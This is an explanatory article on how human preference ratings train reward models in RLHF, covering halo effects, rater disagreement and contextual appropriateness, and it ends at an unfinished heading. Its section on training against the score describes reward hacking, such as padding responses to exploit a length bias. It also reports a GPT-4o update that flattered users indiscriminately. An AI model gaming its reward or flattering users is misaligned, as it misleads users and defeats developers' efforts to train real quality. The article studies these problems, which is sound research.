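# Separating content quality from contextual appropriateness in human feedback for reward models

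## What raters are asked and what a reward model learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Developers use it for qualities they cannot define with a formula, such as clarity or a kind tone. Most people can still read two explanations and say which they prefer. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the method's core intuitions is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect many preferences between responses, train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions to train the language model.

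Raters usually give one verdict per comparison. They may pick a response because it is better written, more accurate, or better suited to its readers, but the recorded verdict looks the same in each case. Researchers who want to separate content quality from contextual appropriateness need to know both whether a response is good and whether it suits the user, setting and purpose, but the data combines these into one judgment. A model trained on these verdicts learns whatever preferences they reflect, and it will apply them in settings the raters never considered.

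### From a choice to a score

Suppose a model generates two correct responses to the prompt "Explain Schrödinger's cat", the thought experiment in which quantum theory seems to leave a cat in a sealed box both alive and dead until somebody looks. Response A is a full technical explanation that covers superposition, entanglement and the measurement problem. Response B explains it in a few plain sentences that a child could follow. A rater reads both and picks one.

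Raters record their preferences in different ways. For its early work on Claude, the AI company Anthropic had raters use an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. Public comparison sites often allow a tie, and many products offer only a thumbs up or down. Most of this detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert, Anthropic's team reduced the eight grades to a binary signal before training, as other teams have done, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. Developers also collect scores for single responses, but they commonly train on the comparisons and keep the scores as metadata.

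*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of RLHF, gives a few reasons for asking raters to compare responses rather than score them. Ranking N responses yields N(N−1)/2 pairs to train on, while scoring them yields only N data points. Raters also find it easier to put two responses in order than to assign each an exact score, and they do it more consistently. The weaker response also gives them a reference point for judging the better one. However, a comparison shows only that the rater preferred one response to the other, and both can be wrong.

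The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward. To connect those numbers to the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁:

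P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater will choose A is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

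Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the observed choices likely. Write y_w for the response that won and y_l for the one that lost. The loss for a single comparison, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the rater chose A and the reward model already scores A one point above B, the loss is about 0.31. If the model scores A one point below B, the loss is about 1.31, and training shifts the model's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. When 70 out of 100 raters choose A, the total loss is lowest with A about 0.85 points above B. The formula does not include the raters' reasons for choosing A.

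### Training against the score

The policy is the language model that developers are training, seen as a rule for producing a response to each prompt. In the reinforcement-learning step the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, a paper from Google DeepMind and two universities on making reward models more robust, write the usual objective as

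maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this step. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from that reference, and β sets the price of drifting. Developers can also skip the training and use best-of-N: generate N responses to a prompt and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

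Either way, the procedure selects for high scores, and the reward model only approximates what raters want. A policy can therefore raise its reward score without improving at what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues point out that if the longer response won in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A policy trained against that model can then raise its score by padding its responses.

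The effect is hard to measure with real raters because their judgements cost money. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore replaces the humans with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. The researchers used its labels to train a second, proxy reward model, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxy. Optimising the proxy's score too far can lower the gold score, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling.

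This also happened in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made it validate nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model called this incredibly powerful. Raters can reasonably prefer encouragement in many conversations, but it was a bad response in this one.

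### What a verdict can contain

The two explanations of the cat could appear in different settings, such as a graduate physics forum or a tutor for ten-year-olds. "Setting" here means the circumstances of use beyond the prompt's wording, such as who is asking and what the product is for. A is the better choice on the forum and B is better for the tutor, although the prompt and both texts are the same in both settings.

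A rater's verdict on such a pair can contain three different judgements. Response-only merit is what the rater could judge without seeing the prompt, which is whether the text is fluent and free of contradictions. Task fit is how well the response does what the prompt asks, including whether it is correct. A well-written account of Pavlov's dogs has response-only merit but no task fit. Merit and task fit together make up quality ("is this good?"). Contextual appropriateness ("is this right here?") is whether the response suits the audience, role, setting and norms in force, including whether the model should answer at all. It is the only part of the verdict on the cat that has to change between the forum and the tutor.

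This division is a working device for reading the research, not an established taxonomy, and its boundaries depend on the prompt. If the prompt reads "Explain Schrödinger's cat to a ten-year-old", the audience is part of the task, and A now falls short on task fit. Real prompts often include the audience or setting in this way. One of the sample prompts that OpenAI published for its InstructGPT model asks for a summary for a second-grade student, and another opens by describing a chatbot that answers reluctantly and with sarcasm. The hard cases are those where the setting is not written down.

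Others have noticed this mixture but divide it differently. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model compresses into one number, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. Chaudhari and colleagues say that the reward encodes both what the task is and preferences among ways of doing it, so that a condescending summary earns less than a neutral one. Their distinction is fairly close to the one between quality and appropriateness, though a condescending tone would probably put readers off in almost any setting.

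The word "context" needs some care, because many papers use it for everything that depends on the prompt. Chaudhari and colleagues treat "context" and "prompt" as synonyms. Liu and colleagues split the causes of a preference into a "contextual signal", which depends on the prompt and the two responses, and "context-free artifacts", such as length and bold type, which depend on the responses alone. Their contextual signal is how much better one response meets the need of the prompt, so it includes plain correctness. The two schemes line up roughly like this:

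| What the rater noticed | Part of the verdict | In the scheme of Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text is fluent and consistent | Response-only merit | Context-free |
| It answers the question correctly | Task fit | Contextual |
| It suits an audience that the prompt names | Task fit and appropriateness overlap | Contextual |
| It suits an audience that the prompt does not name | Contextual appropriateness | No clear place |

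The last row matters most for the cat example. A method can separate "contextual" from "context-free" reward perfectly and still be unable to distinguish the forum from the tutor, because the setting was never among its inputs. Fluency, in the first row, depends on the response alone, so it counts as context-free along with padding and bold type, although most people would want to keep rewarding it.

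### InstructGPT's rating form

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also published the form that the raters filled in, which is still one of the better public views of what raters do. Laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private, and OpenAI later deleted even the full InstructGPT set, of which Lambert recovered a copy. Lambert also notes in his textbook that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

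About 40 contractors rated the responses. For each response, a rater first scored overall quality from 1 to 7, then answered yes/no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, made things up, satisfied a constraint in the prompt, contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class, or expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. One label was "Inappropriate for customer assistant". The rater then ranked all the responses to the prompt, between four and nine of them, from best to worst.

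So OpenAI was already collecting a label for contextual appropriateness alongside its overall verdict, but the reward model does not appear to have used it. Ouyang and colleagues give the Bradley–Terry loss above, averaged over every pair in a ranking (6 pairs for four responses, 36 for nine), with ties dropped. The only human judgement in this loss is which response in each pair ranked higher. It has no term for the yes/no labels or the 1–7 score. The paper describes the yes/no labels as metadata for evaluating finished models, though it never states outright that the reward model ignored them.

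When raters applied the yes/no labels to the finished models, Ouyang and colleagues still found that InstructGPT used language suitable for a customer assistant more often than GPT-3 did. The rankings may well have reflected that preference, but the policy had also trained on example answers written by the contractors before it was trained with the reward model, which could account for part of the gain.

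Raters applied the label by judging every response against a single imagined setting, but most of the prompts did not come from a setting like that. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of prompts were requests for open-ended generation, such as stories or advertisements, and only 8.4% were chat. The raters had little other information about context, since they could not see where a customer would use a response. Earlier in the project they had also marked responses as "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Their example is toxic text, which is harmful in a public chatbot but can be useful for training a toxicity detector. They also thought that developers would want to configure what a model refuses for each application, since the risks differ.

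The meaning of a high rank also depended on the instructions raters were given. When producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. However, they could rank a response higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. To apply this exception, raters had to judge the setting, weigh it against quality, and record the result as a single rank.

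InstructGPT's habit of hedging on easy questions may come from this kind of compression. Its developers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, which is sensible when a question has no settled answer. But when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters tended to favour hedged responses and that the reward model learned this preference. A rater can see that caution suits a disputed question better than an easy one, but the reward model received only the rater's ranking of the responses.

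## Why ratings of different attributes run together

Replacing a single mixed verdict with separate scales for correctness, clarity and suitability for the audience lets a developer train on whichever scores matter, but this only helps if raters judge each attribute separately. OpenAI's raters filled in a form with several scales for InstructGPT. If a rater who likes a response gives it high marks on every scale, such a form records one judgement several times.

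### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2

NVIDIA released the HelpSteer2 dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and the final data cover 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports the correlation between helpfulness and each of the other attributes, both in this dataset and in the older HelpSteer dataset. A correlation of 1 means that two scores have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

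| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness, and rating both adds little information. Verbosity accounts for less than 1%, so these raters were clearly not giving every attribute the same score.

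The correlations also depend on which responses people rated. Stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, and coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so it had little room to vary. Wang and colleagues think factual errors mattered more once nearly every response was coherent. Raters also agreed less about coherence and complexity than about correctness, and noisy ratings correlate less with other ratings.

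The same raters also compared the two responses to each prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.90 between these preferences and the difference in helpfulness scores. So in this data the preference, the helpfulness score and the correctness score are nearly one measurement. However, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

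A wrong answer to a factual question is usually unhelpful, so even a rater who judged correctness and helpfulness separately would give it low marks on both. A correlation of 0.94 between the two ratings therefore doesn't establish that raters can't tell the attributes apart.

### Telling a halo from real merit

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences ratings that are meant to be separate. Psychologists have studied it since at least 1920. In the classic experiment, Nisbett and Wilson (*The Halo Effect*, 1977) filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. People who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while people who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the films, but his accent presumably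 didn't. The raters were unaware that their general opinion of him had affected how they judged his accent.

Without an experiment like this, researchers have to separate the halo from real merit statistically. Suppose Ana and Ben each score four responses from 0 to 10 for correctness and clarity, and an expert panel has already established the true scores. Each response has the same true score on both attributes, so the more correct responses really are clearer.

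| Response | True score, both attributes | Ana, correctness | Ana, clarity | Ben, correctness | Ben, clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ana's correctness and clarity ratings correlate at 0.89 and Ben's at 1.0, so both raters appear to have a halo. Subtracting the true score from each rating gives the residual, which is the rater's error. Ana's errors are +1, −1, +1, −1 on correctness and +1, +1, −1, −1 on clarity. Their correlation is 0, so the high correlation between her raw ratings came entirely from the responses. Ben's errors are +1, −1, +1, −1 on both attributes, so their correlation is 1. Whenever he overrates a response's correctness, he also overrates its clarity, as a rater with a halo would.

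In practice nobody has the true scores, so researchers have to estimate them from the ratings. If Ben is the only rater, the natural estimate for each response is the average of his two scores, which gives 2, 2, 8 and 8. His residuals are then all zero, so researchers can't detect his halo. They can detect it only if the estimate includes ratings from people who see the responses differently.

### An audit of essay scoring

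This problem reversed a result in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an August 2026 audit of language models as essay graders. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. A statistical model estimated each essay's level, each grader's severity and the difficulty of each sub-score. The halo figure is the average correlation between the parts of the sub-scores that these estimates don't explain.

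In the pre-registered comparison, twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official competencies, while trained human raters had scored English essays on a different list of traits. The average halo was .264 for the models and .148 for the humans, a gap just above the .10 margin that Sunkavalli had set in advance. The human average also combined values between .00 and .07 on one set of English essays with .26 on the other.

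When Sunkavalli then had the models score the English essays on the same traits as the humans, and fitted a single statistical model to all the scores, the direction reversed.

| Comparison | Language models | Trained human raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different essays and rubrics, separate calibrations | mean .264 | pooled .148 |
| Same essays and traits, joint calibration (set 7) | median .19 | .36 and .47 |
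| Same essays and traits, joint calibration (set 8) | median .37 | .53 and .59 |

Part of the difference comes from the essays and rubrics, since the ENEM competencies and the English traits may overlap to different degrees regardless of who grades them. The calibration matters at least as much. The same human raters went from .00–.26 when the statistical model contained only humans to .36–.59 when it also contained the language models. The humans' scores were the same in both cases, and only the estimates of each essay's quality changed.

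What happened to Ben probably happened here too. With only two human raters, their own impressions largely determine each essay's estimated level, so much of the halo is counted as part of that level. When language models supply most of the scores, the estimate moves towards the models' scores. Anything that a human consistently sees differently then shows up in all of that person's trait scores at once. If so, the higher human figures partly measure how much the humans' scores differ from the models', and some of that difference could come from the humans noticing something real.

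Sunkavalli regards who has the larger halo as unresolved, which seems right, and notes that the second comparison was run only after the first result was known. The audit is more useful as a warning that a halo figure is hard to interpret without the calibration behind it, and that raw correlations are even harder to interpret. The human raters' raw trait scores correlated at .54 to .74, mostly because strong essays tend to be strong on several traits.

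The audit also found that median halo fell from .31 to .16 when six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call. People remember a response from one question to the next, but a developer could have different people rate different attributes.

### How relevance and tone affect factuality ratings

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, avoided the calibration problem by changing what raters saw. Crowdworkers checked chatbot responses for errors such as factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and self-contradiction. Some of the responses had been written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but gave no reason to expect more factual mistakes. Under the instructions, raters were supposed to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality.

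Raters still marked the misplaced responses down on factuality and self-contradiction. Self-contradiction is part of response-only merit, so poor task fit lowered the score for merit. Scores for repetition and formatting didn't drop. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of a response and then expect errors in the ones they dislike.

Their second experiment varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and the three researchers checked a sample of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers found factual errors in fewer of the authoritative responses than the cautious ones (2.2% vs. 7.1%), but the researchers found them in more (24.6% vs. 12.5%). The researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and the error rates belong to models from 2023, but the gap is large. Whether a confident tone is appropriate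 may depend on the setting. In this experiment, tone also affected whether people thought the content was true, even though they were asked about factuality separately.

Overall scores also tracked specific errors more closely among people who had just checked the response for those errors than among people asked only for an overall rating. Adding attribute questions to a form can therefore change the overall judgement that the developer wanted to break down.

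### Errors that the overall label misses

A good general impression can also hide a specific fault. A summary is faithful only if its source document supports every sentence, so one unsupported sentence out of three should make the whole summary unfaithful. Most datasets contain only one human label per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked in *Averaging Bias* whether those labels follow this rule.

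Five language models judged each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). For a summary scored 1, 1, 0, the strict rule takes the minimum, 0, while a lenient rater might go by the average, 0.67. Zhang and colleagues compared both numbers with the human labels in four datasets. In two datasets, the average matched the labels better for all five models. In the other two, it did so for three of the five, which is much weaker evidence.

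Noisy judging alone would favour the average over the minimum, because a single mistaken sentence judgement can ruin the minimum but barely moves the average. Zhang and colleagues hand-labelled 492 sentences and found that the models' error rates were too low for noise to explain the result. They also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries humans had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

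They call this pattern averaging bias. The name may be slightly too strong, because a rater who overlooks the bad sentence produces the same label as one who notices and forgives it. Either way, a reward model may be trained on a rating that doesn't reflect a fault that should have decided it. A badly misjudged joke in an otherwise suitable letter of condolence might also go unpenalized, although Zhang and colleagues tested only faithfulness.

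### What survives when general quality is removed

Ratings of different attributes run together partly because of halo. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October 2026 working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, has some of the better evidence on whether the ratings also reflect anything specific to each attribute. It reanalyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. The paper analyses seven of these attributes: reflecting the participant's values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity of viewpoints, safety and helpfulness. Participants then held several conversations. In each, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated their favourite response on the seven attributes.

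Chen and colleagues used these last ratings from half of the participants to build a profile of each of the 21 models, such as how factual or how safe people found its responses. They then tested the profiles on the other half. If raters perceive the attributes separately, people in the second half who care more about factuality should give relatively high ratings to models that the first half found factual, and they did. Averaged over the seven attributes, the coefficient for this match was 0.93 rating points, with a standard error of 0.23.

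However, the seven profiles were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. People generally found the same models factual, creative and helpful. Chen and colleagues call the average of the seven "common perceived quality". The correlation could come from a halo effect, or better models could simply be better at most things, and the dataset isn't enough to tell which.

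They then removed common perceived quality from the profiles, leaving only whether a model seemed, for example, more factual than its general standing would suggest. The match with people's priorities fell to 0.29, which was still well above zero (standard error 0.08). As a further check, they paired each priority with the original profile for a different attribute. The coefficient averaged −0.06 over six mismatches, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing.

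Raters therefore do supply information about particular attributes, but each person supplies little. When Chen and colleagues used people's priorities and the model profiles to predict which of two responses someone would rate higher, accuracy changed by 0.02 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over many participants reveals the attribute-specific signal.

### Quality attributes and appropriateness

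How well raters can score attributes separately seems to depend on the kind of question they answer. Raters in HelpSteer2 easily separated verbosity from helpfulness, perhaps because calling a response verbose describes it without praising it. Correctness and helpfulness are both forms of praise, and their scores were very highly correlated.

The descriptive scales don't measure whether a response's level of complexity suits its context. A rater would give the technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat a high complexity score and the child's version a low one, both on the physics forum and with the ten-year-old's tutor. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in language models used as judges, all seven human raters agreed that one response was more heavily qualified and the other more direct, but they split two to five on which was better overall.

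Most of the ratings in these studies concern quality: correctness, coherence, essay-writing skill, faithfulness to a source. PRISM's questions about safety and about reflecting the participant's values come closest to measuring appropriateness. When Chen and colleagues estimated the attributes individually, people's priorities clearly matched the model profiles for safety (0.88, standard error 0.27) but not detectably for values (0.17, standard error 0.29). Participants also treated the values question as dependent on the conversation. When asked whether values had influenced their choice, they answered "not applicable" 21% of the time in open-ended conversations and 5% of the time in conversations about values.

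Even these questions are about a response in the one conversation where it appeared. HelpSteer2, the essay audit and PRISM never had raters judge the same response for two settings, so they can't show whether ratings of quality and contextual appropriateness correlate as closely as ratings of correctness and helpfulness do.

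## What disagreement between raters reveals

Raters who choose different responses to the same prompt may be picturing different readers. Given the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one rater might imagine a physics student and another a child, and each would choose correctly for the reader they imagined. Stating the setting should then remove much of their disagreement. But raters may also disagree because they like different styles, miss an error, or have no real opinion, and stating the setting would then change little. Developers can learn about contextual appropriateness from disagreement only to the extent that it comes from the settings raters imagine.

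### How often raters disagree

Public preference datasets long contained a single label per comparison, either because only one person had rated it or because the publishers had merged several people's labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels behind two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose a response or a tie, and marked any response they chose as slightly or significantly better. In the fuller version of HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response separately. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a difference of one point between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

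A pair counts as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. For example, a pair counts if one rater finds A significantly better and another finds B slightly better, but not if both preferences are slight. By this rule, raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Overall agreement was also low. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

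NVIDIA excluded samples with high rater disagreement from the HelpSteer2 training data. This is a common way to clean data, but it may also remove many cases where the better response depends on context.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate (κ of 0.59 and 0.58), so the frequencies below are rough. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 160%.

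| Cause | What raters differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Kind of difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading of the task to answer | 20% | 22% | Quality or appropriateness |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is nicer | 14% | 22% | Taste |
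| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% | Appropriateness |
| Safety | Declining because of possible harm | 16% | 0% | Appropriateness |
| Capabilities | Declining because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% | Quality |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% | Appropriateness |
| Refuse vs. refuse | How to decline | 20% | 0% | Appropriateness |
| Errors | Mistakes that some raters miss or forgive | 14% | 24% | Quality |

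The last column applies the distinction between quality and appropriateness to the ten causes, and is not from *Diverging Preferences*. In it, "taste" means differences that would probably remain between two people judging for the same reader in the same setting. Zhang and colleagues group complexity with verbosity and format under style, but they describe disagreements over complexity as being about responses that suit people with different backgrounds and goals, which is close to the definition of contextual appropriateness.

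Their example of complexity is a prompt about Schrödinger's cat from someone who overheard the term and wants to know what it means. One response brings in the Copenhagen interpretation, and the other talks more simply about the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. The prompt strongly suggests that the user is a beginner, yet raters still disagreed.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and a preference for a 53-word answer over a 356-word one may reflect personal taste or whether the reader is in a hurry. Underspecified prompts are also hard to classify. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust database server and the other printed a command prompt. Each does the task under one reading of the prompt, and which reading is right depends only on the user's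 purpose.

The prompts also affect how much of the disagreement concerns appropriateness. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, and many of its raters differed over refusals, while the HelpSteer2 sample contained no disagreements about safety. In both samples, disagreements involved style more often than errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as complexity, verbosity and differing interpretations influence over 75% of disagreements, so treating the minority's labels as mistakes would usually be wrong.

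### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained two versions of a reward model on each dataset, one using the majority label for each pair and the other using every rater's label. They tested the models on about 500 held-out pairs, recording for each pair the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all labels |
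| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Raters diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Raters had significant preferences in both directions | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The gap between the models' rewards for the two responses was about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed. This is unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, since a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. But it was also true of models trained on every individual label. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent a split vote as a small gap between the rewards, but to produce that gap on a new pair, a model has to predict from the text that people will disagree. The models apparently didn't learn to do this, though they did partly learn to recognise ties.

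During training, such a reward model pushes the policy as strongly towards one response in a contested pair as towards a response that everyone preferred. If most raters imagined a student when they read about the cat, the policy learns to write for students, even when it is tutoring a ten-year-old.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

A single gap between scores can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds equally good from two responses that split the raters down the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model treats the reward as a normal distribution across raters. The difference between the rewards for A and B is then also normal, with

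mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for raters' tendency to give similar responses similar rewards. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a significant preference for A. The corresponding negative ranges are preferences for B. The area under the curve within each range is the predicted share of raters who will give that label, and training brings these shares closer to the real ones.

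Suppose A and B have equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between A and B. An ordinary reward model would have to assign a gap of zero in both cases.

To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a constant tuned on separate data. The value is low when the means (μ) are close, the spreads (σ) are wide, or both. They also tried a second design on HelpSteer2 that predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5.

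| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, detection | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Accuracy is the share of raters' choices that the model predicts correctly. Detection is the chance that it ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so guessing would give 0.5. Predicting a spread did not reduce accuracy and gave some ability to detect contested pairs, but a model with a detection score of 0.615 still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order nearly four times in ten.

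The spread also doesn't show why raters disagree. The technical explanation of the cat could get a wide spread because raters imagined different readers or because some enjoy physics. And the model can't narrow the spread once a developer knows that the product is a children's tutor.

Zhang and colleagues used the predicted spread to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real user requests. In six of the underspecified prompts, a model had asked the user to clarify, and that response lost in five of them. Where one model complied and another refused, the judge always preferred the one that complied. An evaluation that always picks a winner can therefore penalise a model for asking for context it lacks.

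### Giving raters the missing context

If raters disagree because the prompt leaves out context, adding that context should make them agree more. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations* with prompts such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may depend on whether the user has high blood pressure.

They represented the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Starting with 3,580 prompts from five benchmarks, they kept the 1,881 that three language models all rated as needing more context. The models wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers to each, and only questions that all three models rated as important were kept. GPT-4o then picked one answer per question so that the answers were consistent with each other. Each prompt had about nine questions in the end. In a check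 of 154 prompts, most human raters considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic, so the added context was plausible but included some unimportant questions.

Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, both saw it. For each model pair and condition, three people judged the responses to each of 100 prompts. The table gives the percentage of their verdicts that matched the majority for that prompt.

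| Who saw the context | GPT-4o vs. Gemini-1.5-Flash | Claude-3.5-Sonnet vs. Llama-3.1-405B | Gemma-2-27B vs. Jamba-1.5-Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 70.7 | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| Raters only | 75.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| Raters and models | 76.0 | 74.7 | 74.3 |

These percentages look higher than they are, because three people choosing at random between A, B and a tie would average about 63%.

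The second row tests most directly whether missing context causes disagreement, because the models wrote their responses without the context, as in the first row, and only the raters saw it. Agreement among human raters rose for all three pairs, by 2.7 to 5.3 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant, and they closed only 9% to 16% of the gap to full agreement. The one significant increase among human raters, 8.7 points for Claude and Llama, came when the models had seen the context too. Agreement among language models acting as judges rose more, by 8 to 11 points, when only the judges saw the context, and all three increases were significant.

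Even the small gains among human raters may not come entirely from context. Raters who saw the follow-up answers had to check whether each response satisfied each answer before giving an overall preference. Raters without context had no checklist. Hosking and colleagues found that checking responses for specific errors changes people's overall scores, so the checklist alone may have made verdicts more alike. A fairer comparison would give both groups a checklist.

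Context also changed which model won. Without it, human raters preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When only the raters saw the context, the result was nearly the same, at 51% to 41%. When the models saw it as well, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Gemma and Jamba also swapped places only when the models saw the context. The human rankings therefore changed because some models used the context better, and there is little sign that raters had misjudged the original responses. With language models as judges, the winner changed in all three pairs as soon as the judges saw the context.

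Raters also explained their choices. When they had context, they cited relevance and correctness more often, and surface features such as style, tone and length somewhat less often. The shift was about 5 to 7 percentage points for people and language models combined.

### Whether raters have a preference to report

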